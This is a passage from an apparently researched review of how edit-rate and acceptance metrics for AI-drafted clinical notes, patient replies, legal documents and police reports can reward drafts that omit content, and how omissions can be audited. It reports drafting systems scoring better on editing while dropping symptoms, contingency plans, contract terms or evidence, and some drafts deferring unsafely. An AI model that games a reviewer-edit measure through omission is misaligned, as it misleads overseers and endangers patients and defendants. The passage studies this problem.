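The acceptance figure can't distinguish these explanations because it excludes anything physicians add. It also covers only the notes physicians kept, so it leaves out rejected drafts, which may well include the least complete ones. The paper puts kept notes at 29% of sessions. That share may be low partly because the software doesn't count a note as kept when physicians copy sections into the chart by hand. Some clinicians at Irvine also used the scribe only for sections they considered reliable.

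San Francisco's monitoring program treats automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, as something to track alongside usage and workflow. Yazdany's talk cited work by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues that follows editing over time, with separate results for the history and for the assessment and plan. Separating them is useful because a drop in editing could mean different things in each. In the history, it might mean that the scribe has stopped padding. In the plan, where clinicians add the most, it might mean that the drafts now include the doctor's reasons or that doctors have stopped adding them, and someone would have to read the plans to tell which.

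## Edit records from AI-drafted patient messages

Clinicians can read the patient's question while they review a drafted reply, so they should notice gaps more easily than in a visit note. But they can also discard the draft and write a new reply, and some edit figures exclude discarded drafts.

### Using the draft or starting afresh

Most of the published records come from a drafting tool in Epic's health-record software, which the Dutch hospital described earlier also used. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's use at Stanford in 2023. The model that wrote the drafts received the patient's message, the latest clinic note and selected data from the chart. The tool skipped messages that had an attachment, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. A quarter of the replies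 that clinicians sent had no draft, mostly for these reasons.

Studies usually count a click on "Start with Draft" as using the draft, even if the clinician then deletes nearly all of it.

Suppose two systems each draft 100 replies of 50 words (the numbers are invented, and both rates divide by the draft's length):

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that clinicians use | 80 | 40 |
| Words edited in each used draft | 15 | 10 |
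| Edit rate, used drafts only | 30% | 20% |
| Edit rate, counting every word of a rejected draft as edited | 44% | 68% |

System B has the lower edit rate on used drafts because clinicians discarded most of its drafts, and the rate leaves those out. The bottom row includes every draft, but it underrates the systems because some clinicians start from a blank page out of habit.

The Dutch hospital's records show how much this can matter. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues divided 919 replies into three groups:

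| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median overlap with draft (ROUGE-1) | Median words in draft | Median words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 16% | 49 | 34 |
| Started from the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 58% | 50 | 37 |
| Started from the draft, at least 10% match | 227 | 86% | 53 | 54 |

(The 10% cutoff uses a different word-matching score, BLEU-1, which is how the middle group can have an overlap of 58%.)

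The paper's headline figure of 86% similarity comes from the bottom row, which covers only a quarter of the replies. The researchers reasonably separated the middle group because some clinicians may have clicked the wrong button. But others in that group presumably tried to fix the draft and gave up, and an edit rate should include their work. The paper also reports that clinicians "adjusted" 18% of the words in the bottom group. That figure compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply, so a completely rewritten reply of the same length would score 0%.

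Use of the drafts varied widely by department. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%, so an average over used drafts is weak evidence of how well the tool worked in oncology.

### The first deployments

Garcia and colleagues followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. The paper's averages imply that clinicians used about 1,400 of the 9,621 drafts overall, or 14%. This share is lower because clinicians with more drafts tended to use a smaller share of them. Primary care pharmacists used 44%, while the doctors and advanced practice providers they worked with used 15%.

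Reading and writing times did not change significantly, but the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot reported that their workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Drafts may therefore help in ways that time and edit counts don't measure, although fewer than half the clinicians answered both surveys and the study had no comparison group.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians at the University of California, San Diego, to receive drafts either immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments received no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, with no significant change in the time spent replying. These results cover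 replies that physicians wrote from scratch as well as those that used a draft.

Both studies date from the first months of the technology, and neither measured edit distance.

### One draft, sentence by sentence

Tai-Seale and colleagues published a 103-word draft beside the 59-word reply that a physician sent. The patient had a knee that was improving and an elbow that hurt. Paraphrased and sorted by kind of wording, the draft reads:

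| Sentence in the draft | Kind of wording | Physician's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Glad the knee pain has improved by itself | Specific | Kept |
| Important to discuss the elbow and find the best course of action | Template text | Deleted |
| An X-ray or physical therapy may be needed, to be decided at the appointment on a given date | Hedged, with a specific date | Rewritten |
| No test results are available yet | Specific | Deleted |
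| Where to find results in the patient portal | Template text | Deleted |
| Book another appointment for any other concerns | Template text | Deleted |

The physician wrote instead that X-rays were unlikely to show much unless the patient had had a fall or another sudden injury, and that an examination should come first. This reply also hedges and sends the patient to the appointment, but its hedge specifies what would change the answer, and it gives a reason for waiting.

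Nothing in the draft was plainly wrong, and a busier physician might have sent it. This physician kept only the first sentence, so physicians do sometimes edit vague and standard wording. The deleted text included the sentence about test results. If the patient had asked about them, the final reply was less complete than the draft on that point.

In another of the published examples, a patient asked about a higher dose of a drug. The draft recommended an appointment to discuss it and promised that the physician would review the records to see whether the patient needed lab tests. The physician kept the pleasantries, raised the concern about the dose directly, and wrote that the records showed no need for tests before the next visit. Sending the draft unedited would have given a better edit-distance score, but the physician would still have had to review the records.

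### Use and editing in later studies

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live use. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%. In one pilot, by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts and made few or no edits to only 2.6%. If both percentages refer to all drafts, clinicians made few or no edits to about 15% of the drafts they used. Use in that pilot later rose to 35.8%, after 17 nurses had joined.

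The 2026 review *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly reports low adoption and a "near-universal need for clinician edits before sending". There is little evidence in these records that anyone had successfully tuned a tool for few edits. However, most of the studies tested GPT-4 or older models, so they are a poor guide to how often clinicians edit drafts from late-2026 models.

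A newer comparison suggests that clinicians do object to missing content when asked to judge it. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages, drafted by Epic's tool and by two systems the institution ran itself. Epic's drafts trailed the others most on completeness and empathy and less on correctness, and the clinicians expected them to need more editing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if omissions lower edit rates, although, as in the Davis survey, being asked may have made the clinicians more alert to gaps.

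### Replies that only defer

Suppose a patient writes that her lips have been swollen since the morning and asks whether lisinopril could be the cause. The draft reply thanks her for her message and asks her to book an appointment. Nothing in it is false, and if a clinician sends it unchanged, it adds nothing to the edit count. But the draft leaves out that swollen lips can be the start of a reaction to lisinopril that closes the airway, and that she needs emergency care. If she had asked whether to fast before a blood test, the same reply would be harmless but still wouldn't answer her question.

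Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality of Generative Artificial Intelligence Replies*, looked for related faults in 201 drafts at Ohio State University. Two primary care physicians read each draft beside the patient's message. For 58 drafts (29%), at least one physician judged that the reply did not address what the patient wanted to know. After discussion, they agreed that 39 drafts (19%) proposed an inappropriate or premature next step. One such step was agreeing to a patient's request for a blood test when the physician should first have asked more questions.

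On average, the two physicians would have used about 107 of the 201 drafts (53%), and they expected more than half of those to need only minor edits or none. Yet only 53 of the 201 drafts were free of faults, so at least half of the drafts they would have used had at least one. Some of these faults concerned tone, which matters less than a missing answer. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, which had no access to clinic notes. After the pilot, the four physicians still taking part voted unanimously against adopting the tool.

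In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, by Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, with and without GPT-4's drafts. According to Hu and colleagues, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. Lee and colleagues add that the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

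Chen's study also suggests that drafts influence what clinicians write. Replies written with a draft were longer than those written without one and varied less between physicians. GPT-4's replies contained more education and less direct action than the physicians'. A clinician who starts from such a draft may edit the explanation without considering whether the patient should come in today. Consistent replies can be a benefit, but clinicians working from similar drafts could all miss the same emergency.

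Drafts may defer for reasons unrelated to edit counts. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* points to deliberate guardrails that limit how confidently the model gives medical information. These are meant to prevent invented facts and overreliance, but they may also explain why physicians more often found the model's replies unhelpful. A model without the clinic notes may also be unable to give a better answer.

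Deferral is right when the answer depends on an examination or a test, as it did with the elbow. A useful deferral explains why the patient needs to be seen, how soon, and what to do if she gets worse in the meantime. Guessing at a diagnosis to spare her a visit may make the draft more satisfying to read but also more dangerous.

Clinicians don't always accept deferrals. Some of the San Diego physicians complained that the drafts recommended appointments too often. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) found that when nine eye doctors answered questions about cataract surgery, one of their main kinds of edit was adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. The doctors also sometimes trusted the drafts too readily. Generic wording therefore leads some reviewers to make more edits but not others, and none of these studies measured how often a clinician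 sends a bare deferral unchanged.

### Long drafts with missing content

In every study in Hu's review that compared lengths, AI replies were considerably longer than clinicians' own. In one, the AI replies to unhappy patients were about three times as long. This suggests that developers had not been selecting drafts for brevity.

Long drafts can still omit important content, such as questions about symptoms. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages. Of the drafts from three small off-the-shelf models, 89% included an assessment of the patient's condition, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Only 2% of the drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

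Another language model estimated what a clinician would have to delete from each draft and add to it. This gives two scores. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and completeness, C, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. Seegmiller and colleagues combine them as

edit-F1 = 2 × P × C / (P + C),

where a higher score means less editing. The table gives averages for the three models on 300 real messages. Paid clinicians had written the replies for comparison, without the usual time pressure. The last column covers two further sets of messages as well. It shows how many drafts included a contingency plan, such as whom to call if the patient becomes dizzy.

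| Version of the models | Precision | Completeness | Edit-F1 | Drafts with a contingency plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Prompt describing eight themes of a good reply | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Trained to imitate 144,000 real replies | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Trained to prefer replies that cover the themes | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 25% |

The most complete drafts had the worst edit score. Training on real replies improved the score even though completeness fell from 0.26 to 0.16, because the drafts contained much less text to delete.

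As a rough calculation, suppose the clinician wants to send 50 words. At the scores in the first row, the draft would contain 13 of them among about 186 words, so the clinician would delete 173 words and add 37. At the scores in the third row, the draft would contain 8 of them among about 53 words, so the clinician would delete 45 and add 42. Total edits fall from 210 words to 87, even though the number of missing words rises from 37 to 42.

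This is the clearest sign in the research on messages that a measure of editing can favor a less complete draft. The models in the third row imitated replies that clinicians had sent in their work, which may often have been terse, and no model was trained on edit counts. The calculation assumes that the clinician adds everything missing from the draft, so the shorter drafts' advantage came entirely from needing fewer deletions. If reviewers overlooked some gaps, that advantage would be larger.

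The models in the bottom two rows have the same edit-F1, but one gave a contingency plan in 25% of drafts and the other in 2%. Clinicians gave one in 22% of replies. The edit score alone gives no reason to prefer the model that more often tells patients when to seek help.

A missing plan is not always an omission, though. Clinicians rarely agreed on which replies needed one, and some thought such plans burden patients more than they help. The 22% may also be higher than in ordinary practice, because two of the three sets of replies came from clinicians the researchers had asked to keep the themes in mind.

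Clinicians may heavily edit a competent draft because they would have answered differently, so any edit count is a limited measure of quality. On 40 semi-synthetic messages that several clinicians answered, using one clinician's reply as the draft for another gave an edit-F1 of only 0.24. The best commercial system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the themes in its prompt, scored 0.26 on the larger set those messages came from.

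Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes from this research that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one. The edit estimates make that plausible, but the study didn't time anyone, and deleting a paragraph is quicker than typing one. At the Dutch hospital, the median total time was 153 seconds for replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft and 157 seconds for replies written from scratch.

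### Asking for shorter drafts

Hospitals can also change the prompt, and Hu and colleagues describe several attempts in live use, with mixed results. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, new prompts reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings but did not change how often clinicians used the drafts. In another, by Yan and colleagues, physicians accepted significantly more drafts after several rounds of changes. In a third, some replies became useful once the prompt gave the model more information by including the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit. None of these results isolates the effect of asking for fewer words.

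The most explicit request for brevity is in a survey, *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, in which Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-3.5 to keep its replies preferably under 150 characters, or about 25 words. Before the San Diego physicians received drafts, their own replies had median lengths of 214 and 276 characters in the two groups. Kaur, Budko and colleagues also instructed the model to ask follow-up questions if it lacked information, and to have the patient come in if the problem was very urgent or needed an examination.

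Forty-nine clinicians rated ten of these replies and ten written by doctors, without knowing which were which. The AI replies scored 3.94 out of 5 for relevance and 4.05 for medical accuracy, compared with 3.81 and 3.95 for the doctors' replies. Neither difference was statistically significant. Short replies can evidently satisfy clinicians who read them carefully.

But the AI and the doctors had answered different messages, and the survey did not cover what each reply left out. A reply that tells the patient to come in could score well on relevance and accuracy without answering her question. To test whether shorter drafts leave out more, researchers would need to compare short and long drafts for the same messages, checking each against the patient's question and chart.

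## Legal documents drafted with AI

No published study appears to measure both how lawyers edit AI drafts and what those drafts leave out. Research on clinical notes is well ahead. Zhou and colleagues used 98,311 pairs of AI-drafted and finalized note sections, and no similar dataset seems to exist for contracts or court filings. The evidence on legal drafting comes from tests of AI systems, official rules and vendors' documents.

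Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence* that a New York State Bar Association report advises legal aid organizations to track the percentage of AI outputs that reviewers accept on first review, which is close to the share left unedited. Williams warns that a high percentage may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The bar association also wants these organizations to track error rates, but Williams argues that methods for this do not yet exist for most legal tasks.

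At least one legal study, *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), used edit distance to compare AI-written citations with an expert answer key. The typical wrong citation was dozens of character changes away from the right one. Because the answer key is complete, a missing page number always counts as an error, whereas in a comparison with a lawyer-reviewed document it counts only if the lawyer filled it in.

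### Missing and badly worded contract terms

Suppose a clinic hires a software company to store patient records, and they agree to cap the company's liability at $500,000, with an exception for data breaches. If the draft contract words the exception vaguely, as "excluding certain data incidents", the clinic's lawyer can see that the phrase is unclear. If she misses it, the clinic can still argue in court over its meaning. If the draft omits the exception, the remaining cap is clear and ordinary. After a breach that costs the clinic $3 million, it could recover only $500,000 and would have no ambiguous wording to dispute.

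The law fills some gaps in a contract, but an omission still hurts whichever side needed the missing term. If a contract sets no deadline, courts often require performance within a reasonable time. If it doesn't cap the company's liability, the company generally owes whatever damages the law allows, which helps the clinic and could ruin the company.

Lawyers probably make few edits to standard clauses for good reasons. They know how courts have read these clauses, the other side has often signed similar ones, and new wording could lead to new disputes. But a lawyer can approve familiar wording without asking whether the deal needs an exception, so a low edit count is weak evidence that a standard clause suits the deal.

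*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) tested 22 types of AI-drafted clauses. It warns, for example, about polished privacy clauses that fail to separate the duties of a data controller, which decides how to use personal data, from those of a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under its "Max Severity Principle", high marks elsewhere can't hide a critical defect, as they can in DeepScribe's averaged score. But scoring one clause at a time can't show whether a contract lacks a clause it needs.

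Other tests cover contract review, since a firm might use one model to check another's draft. *ContractEval* (2025) had 19 models search commercial contracts for particular kinds of clause and measured how often they wrongly answered that there was no related clause. Prompting the models to reason could make their answers more concise but less correct. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) planted ten types of subtle defect in contracts to test whether models would find them. These benchmarks measure what AI reviewers miss, which may differ from what lawyers miss.

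*Parthenon Law* (2026) found omissions in larger pieces of legal work by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). Some agents dropped required contracts or sections, which the study calls "silent content omission". Others lost planned sections while rewriting long documents, or cited spreadsheets they had never opened. The findings are qualitative, so they show that omissions occur but not how often. They also show that omissions can have purely technical causes, such as a failed rewrite.

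### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose the clinic and the company agree by email that the company must report any data breach within 48 hours. The clinic's lawyer reviews a draft that handles this deadline in one of three ways. After the parties sign, the company takes ten days to report a breach.

| Draft | Words edited if the lawyer corrects it | Consequence if the lawyer leaves it as drafted |
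|---|---|---|
| "The Supplier shall notify the Customer of any data breach within 48 hours of discovering it." | 0 | The company has clearly broken the contract |
| "The Supplier shall notify the Customer of any data breach within a reasonable time." | 5 | The parties have to argue about whether ten days was reasonable |
| No clause about notice | 16 | The clinic has no claim for late notice unless another clause or data protection law provides one |

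If the draft had stated the wrong deadline, such as 72 hours, the lawyer would have needed to change only one word. Suppose the drafting system has a 40% chance of getting the number wrong and the lawyer catches 80% of such errors, as in the earlier expected-edit model. Stating a deadline then leads to an average of 0.32 edited words. Omitting the clause would lead to fewer edited words only if lawyers noticed the gap less than one time in 50, and the vague version would only if they corrected it less than about one time in 16.

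The share of drafts left unedited ignores the size of an edit, so it gives a different result from counting edited words. On this measure, the vague clause and the missing clause each do better than a stated deadline if lawyers correct them less than 32% of the time. A firm that chose between systems by this share could therefore easily favor one that omits deadlines, which would rarely happen if it counted edited words.

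Vague wording can also be the better choice. If nobody can predict how long a breach will take to investigate, a fixed deadline may be impossible to meet in one case and too generous in another. The parties may prefer to sign now rather than negotiate for a week over an event that will probably never happen. The software company's lawyer might also propose "a reasonable time" because it gives the company more flexibility. Once the parties have agreed on 48 hours by email, though, "a reasonable time" no longer records their agreement, whichever side the lawyer represents.

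### Legal research and court filings

When AI drafts a brief (a written argument to a court), a lawyer can look up every case it cites and remove any that don't exist. The draft may also omit a decision that the court has to follow, or a fact that matters to the argument. Williams argues that reviewing the draft cannot reveal such omissions even in principle, because the lawyer would have to redo the research. This goes a little too far, since an experienced lawyer may remember the missing case, though nothing in the draft will prompt her to.

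Court rules tend to focus on errors visible in the text. Under New York's 2026 model rule, people who file AI-assisted documents must review them carefully and make sure they contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases". A filing with no fabricated cases could still omit the most important precedent. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings neglect controlling appellate decisions.

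Legal research tools can give false answers or incomplete ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters after legal research companies had advertised their tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. Each product hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. The study scored incomplete answers separately from false ones. A tool can hallucinate less by answering less, so a lawyer who compared only hallucination rates might choose the tool that left out more. The rates are too old to describe current products.

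Newer work that Williams reviews does not make this distinction. A 2026 benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted citation errors in legal briefs. The detector that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The detectors reliably caught citations to nonexistent cases but not misrepresentations of real ones. A case that a brief omits has no citation to check. In another study, law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to answers from other professors, but the study did not measure whether the answers were complete.

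Lawyers can measure completeness in electronic discovery, where software searches a fixed collection of documents for those relevant to a case. They label a sample by hand and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted such estimates for over a decade. Completeness is harder to measure in a brief, because there is no fixed collection of everything that belongs in it.

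### How legal review exposes gaps

Contract lawyers often have a checklist of expected terms or a precedent (an earlier contract for a similar deal). If the precedent has a notice clause and the draft doesn't, they can find the gap by comparing the two. Lawyers therefore probably notice missing standard terms more often than doctors notice missing symptoms. The comparison helps less with a term that appears only in the negotiation emails. And if the precedent lacked a useful carve-out, a draft that copied it would look complete.

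*In With the Old* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compares a legal text with a list of requirements, identifies what is missing and prompts the user for it. The user's answers then go into the finished text. This can repair an omission that no one has noticed, provided the requirement is on the list.

The other side's lawyer also reads the contract, but for a different client. The software company's lawyer would point out a missing liability cap, because the cap protects the company, but would have no reason to mention a missing carve-out that protects the clinic. Negotiation can also inflate edit counts. If a firm compares its first draft with the signed contract, every concession to the other side counts as an edit, even if the draft recorded the client's wishes perfectly.

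In court, the opponent has a strong reason to point out a decision that a brief omits. By then the lawyer has already filed the brief, and the correction appears in the opponent's document, so the edit count for the original draft remains zero.

### Police reports and Draft One

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts police reports from recorded audio. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) states that hundreds of US police departments use it. Nearly all US criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to resolve a case. A defense lawyer could compare the report with the footage, but many cases end before the report can be tested at trial.

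In an Australian test on a past case, Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the footage found that she had said there were no threats. If the draft had left out her statement, it would have contained nothing false for the officer to catch, and the report would have lacked evidence that favored the suspect.

Draft One doesn't process the video, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group. So it can't mention a knife on a table unless someone talks about it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) tells officers to add their own observations and advises them to describe events aloud while recording, as some clinicians do for their scribes.

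Draft One also marks some of its own gaps. Axon instructs the model to write an INSERT prompt wherever a report needs a detail that the model doesn't have, such as a suspect's height. The software rejects a report that still contains a prompt, though EFF points out that an officer can quickly delete the prompt instead of supplying the detail. The prompts make omissions easier to notice, but only those the model detects. They also increase editing, because an officer has to replace or delete each one, while a draft that left out the height without a prompt might need no edit. A company that selected strictly for few edits would therefore have a reason to remove the prompts.

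Departments can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words before submitting it, or just warn those who change less. The edits serve as evidence that the officer read the draft. Replacing an INSERT prompt counts toward the minimum but deleting one does not, which encourages officers to supply the detail. Deleting or moving other words does count, so with a 10% minimum, an officer could satisfy the rule for a 400-word draft by deleting two accurate 20-word sentences. In a department that enforces a minimum, a high edit rate may therefore be due more to the rule than to the drafts.

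Draft length also affects these counts. Officers can choose a draft of around 200 words, 300 to 500, or 600 to 800. Axon promotes this choice as a way to "reduce the need for manual adjustments". For the same incident, the short draft will usually leave out more, and it gives the officer fewer words to correct.

Nobody can calculate an edit rate without the original draft. In 2025, EFF reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep its drafts, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had explained that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of report narratives themselves. That percentage alone can't show whether the drafts were nearly complete or the officers added too little.

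Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for a feature that keeps original drafts. According to its 2026 guide, the feature is off by default and available only to US agencies. It stores the first draft but not the officer's intermediate edits. If the agency also has the final report, the first draft is enough to calculate the edit distance.

California's Penal Code section 13663 now requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that its facts are correct. Agencies must also keep an audit trail that identifies the footage behind each report. An auditor with the footage and both versions could find details that the AI draft left out and the officer didn't add. However, the section doesn't require agencies to keep the footage, so an audit of an old case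 may depend on other retention rules.

EFF credits Utah with leading on the issue alongside California. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept AI-assisted police narratives. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, November 2026) reported that police in Maricopa County, Arizona, had received an email about disclosing AI use. A disclosure shows that AI helped with a report, but not what the officer changed.

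Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a vendor may want reports to omit unflattering details about other police technology it sells. Original drafts could also help investigate this concern by showing whether the AI omitted a detail or the officer removed it.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a program in which the company compares drafts with submitted reports to learn how accurate the drafts are. The program sorts what officers add into groups such as physical evidence, witness statements and legal details. Checking these additions against the transcript, as Akhlaghi and colleagues did for clinical notes, would help show which ones correct omissions in the drafts.

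According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, the company is also building a feature that will infer an agency's style and formatting rules from pairs of drafts and final reports. The aim is "reducing the manual edits" that officers make. The feature resembles CIPHER, the system that inferred users' preferences from their edits. Axon will keep only rules that appear in more than 60% of an agency's pairs and says the rules will not cover content.

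That threshold should stop the system from learning to omit a fact that matters in only one case, but it gives less protection against common habits. If most officers in an agency deleted bystanders' remarks, the software might adopt a style rule that omits them, and future drafts would need fewer edits but contain less evidence. Axon plans to review the rules periodically, and reviewers could catch such a rule if they recognized that it affected content.

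## Measures that show omission, vague wording and template text

Suppose two systems draft notes for the same visits, and 1,000 items belong in those notes. System A's drafts contain 950 of the items and system B's contain 800. Reviewers restore a fifth of whatever is missing, and the edit rate, measured against final length, comes to 5% for both. (The numbers are invented.)

| | System A | System B |
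|---|---|---|
| Items in the drafts | 950 | 800 |
| Missing items that reviewers restore | 10 | 40 |
| Items in the final documents | 960 | 840 |
| Completeness of the final documents | 96% | 84% |
| Completeness of the drafts, judged against all 1,000 items | 95% | 80% |
| Completeness of the drafts, judged against the final documents | 99% | 95% |

The edit rates can match because reviewers also make other changes. If each item takes ten words, reviewers add 100 words to A's drafts and replace another 380 for style or accuracy. They add 400 words to B's drafts and replace only 20.

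If a hospital uses the signed notes as its answer key, the gap between the systems shrinks from 15 points to 4 (bottom row), because the 160 items that B's reviewers never restored are also missing from the key. If reviewers restored nothing, both systems would score 100%.

Notes that clinicians write from scratch are not a reliable reference standard either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that these notes averaged 10.7 and 7.1 material discrepancies with the transcript in the two public collections it checked.

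### Checking a sample against the source record

The most direct measure of omission is an audit. Auditors draw a random sample of cases, use the recording, chart or case file to list what each document should contain, and only then look for each item in the draft and the final version. Items missing from both versions are retained omissions.

Audits are slow, but comparing two systems doesn't require a huge one. In the example, about 100 items from each system would usually be enough to show that the system scoring 96% is better than the one scoring 84%, if items went missing independently. Items from the same visit probably tend to go missing together, so a real audit would need more. Rare omissions are much harder to catch. If one note in 200 has a dangerous omission, a sample of 100 notes has only a 39% chance of including at least one such note.

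Auditors also have to agree on which omissions matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two language models graded the same details by importance and agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written grading guide, agreement rose to 0.66, although the researchers also used a different pair of models. Two clinicians later applied the guide to separate sets of findings. Of their 32 grades, 25 matched the existing ones exactly and the other seven were off by one level.

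Software can do much of the checking. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, split a human-written reference note into claims that each state one fact. An evaluating model then decides whether the draft supports each claim, which gives

claim recall = reference claims the draft supports / all reference claims.

The same procedure in the other direction gives

claim precision = draft claims the reference supports / all draft claims.

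Claim recall measures completeness. Claim precision falls when a draft contains something false, and also when it contains something true that the reference writer didn't think worth recording. The faithful note about the painful knee makes four claims: the right knee hurts, it has hurt for six weeks, stairs make it worse, and it gave way twice last week. The three rewritings from earlier would score roughly as follows:

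| Draft | Claim recall | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|
| "Right knee pain for six weeks, worst going down stairs" | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| "Right knee pain for some weeks, with possible instability at times" | 1/4 | 3/3 |
| "Knee symptoms reviewed and management options discussed with patient" | 0/4 | 0/2 |

Hedging lowers claim recall because "some weeks" does not establish "six weeks". It does not change claim precision, so a team that checked only whether statements were supported would rate the hedged draft as perfect.

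Medical experts' preferences agreed with DocLens scores substantially more often than with older measures based on word overlap. The main weakness of DocLens is its reliance on a reference text. A hospital that uses signed notes as the reference gets the misleading result in the bottom row of the first table.

Errors by the evaluating model distort scores less than a bad reference does. On a test of medical reasoning, GPT-4 judged about 92% of statements correctly. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, system A's drafts would score 88% and system B's 75%, so the gap would still be about 13 points.

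Extracting claims directly from the transcript avoids the reference problem but also picks up small talk and repetition. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a simple version that extracted about 62 facts per visit. The method flagged 98.7% of complete notes as incomplete, because no sensible note includes everything said during the visit.

### Whether language models notice missing text

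It would be cheaper to give a model the transcript and the note and ask whether anything is missing. Early results were poor even on an easier task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, number sequences and code changes, along with copies that had about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked for the missing parts. A short program could do this perfectly, but the best model averaged 71.2 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed items and false reports.

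Three of the models were also tested on finding lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code, far above their scores for omissions. The models were also worse at identifying omissions when there were fewer of them, which suggests that a single missing symptom in a note may be hard to detect.

Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to other pieces. A deleted line leaves no text for this mechanism to work on. Consistent with this, marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3. A hospital can't use this remedy because it would need to know where the gaps are.

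Newer models have largely solved the easy parts of the benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 23 or 45 on code changes, depending on how the researchers implemented the test.

Omissions are harder to detect in clinical notes because a note rewords and condenses the conversation, so a missing fact may not show up as a missing line. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this by planting single errors in notes and asking models to score each flawed note and its intact version. Counting ties as half correct, the eight basic designs ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

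More detailed instructions and repeated questioning helped little. It helped much more to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-written prompt that asks about omissions | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| One prompt that lists the facts, then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
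| Separate steps to list, grade and check the facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

The most expensive method, which uses separate steps, identifies the missing fact and grades its importance, while the single prompt in the middle row returns only a score. Both methods miss most omissions when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such omissions, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, so the researchers propose scoring each section separately, but they have not tested this.

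The cut-offs also failed on real scribe notes. At its original setting, the single prompt flagged 85% of notes with a verified omission, but also 44% of notes that an earlier audit had cleared. Some of those cleared notes may have had omissions that the strict audit rejected. After the researchers reset the cut-off, the prompt flagged 32% of the notes with verified omissions and 5% of the cleared notes. The lead author works at Composo, whose production judge was among those tested and did poorly on omissions.

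A detector that misses most omissions is still useful for comparing two systems. At the rates in the table, the single prompt would flag about 12% of notes from a system that omitted something in 20% of them, and about 25% of notes from a system that did so in 60%. The ranking is right, but the gap looks much smaller than it is. The comparison works only if the detector is equally good at spotting both systems' omissions, and fluent template text might make one system's omissions harder to spot.

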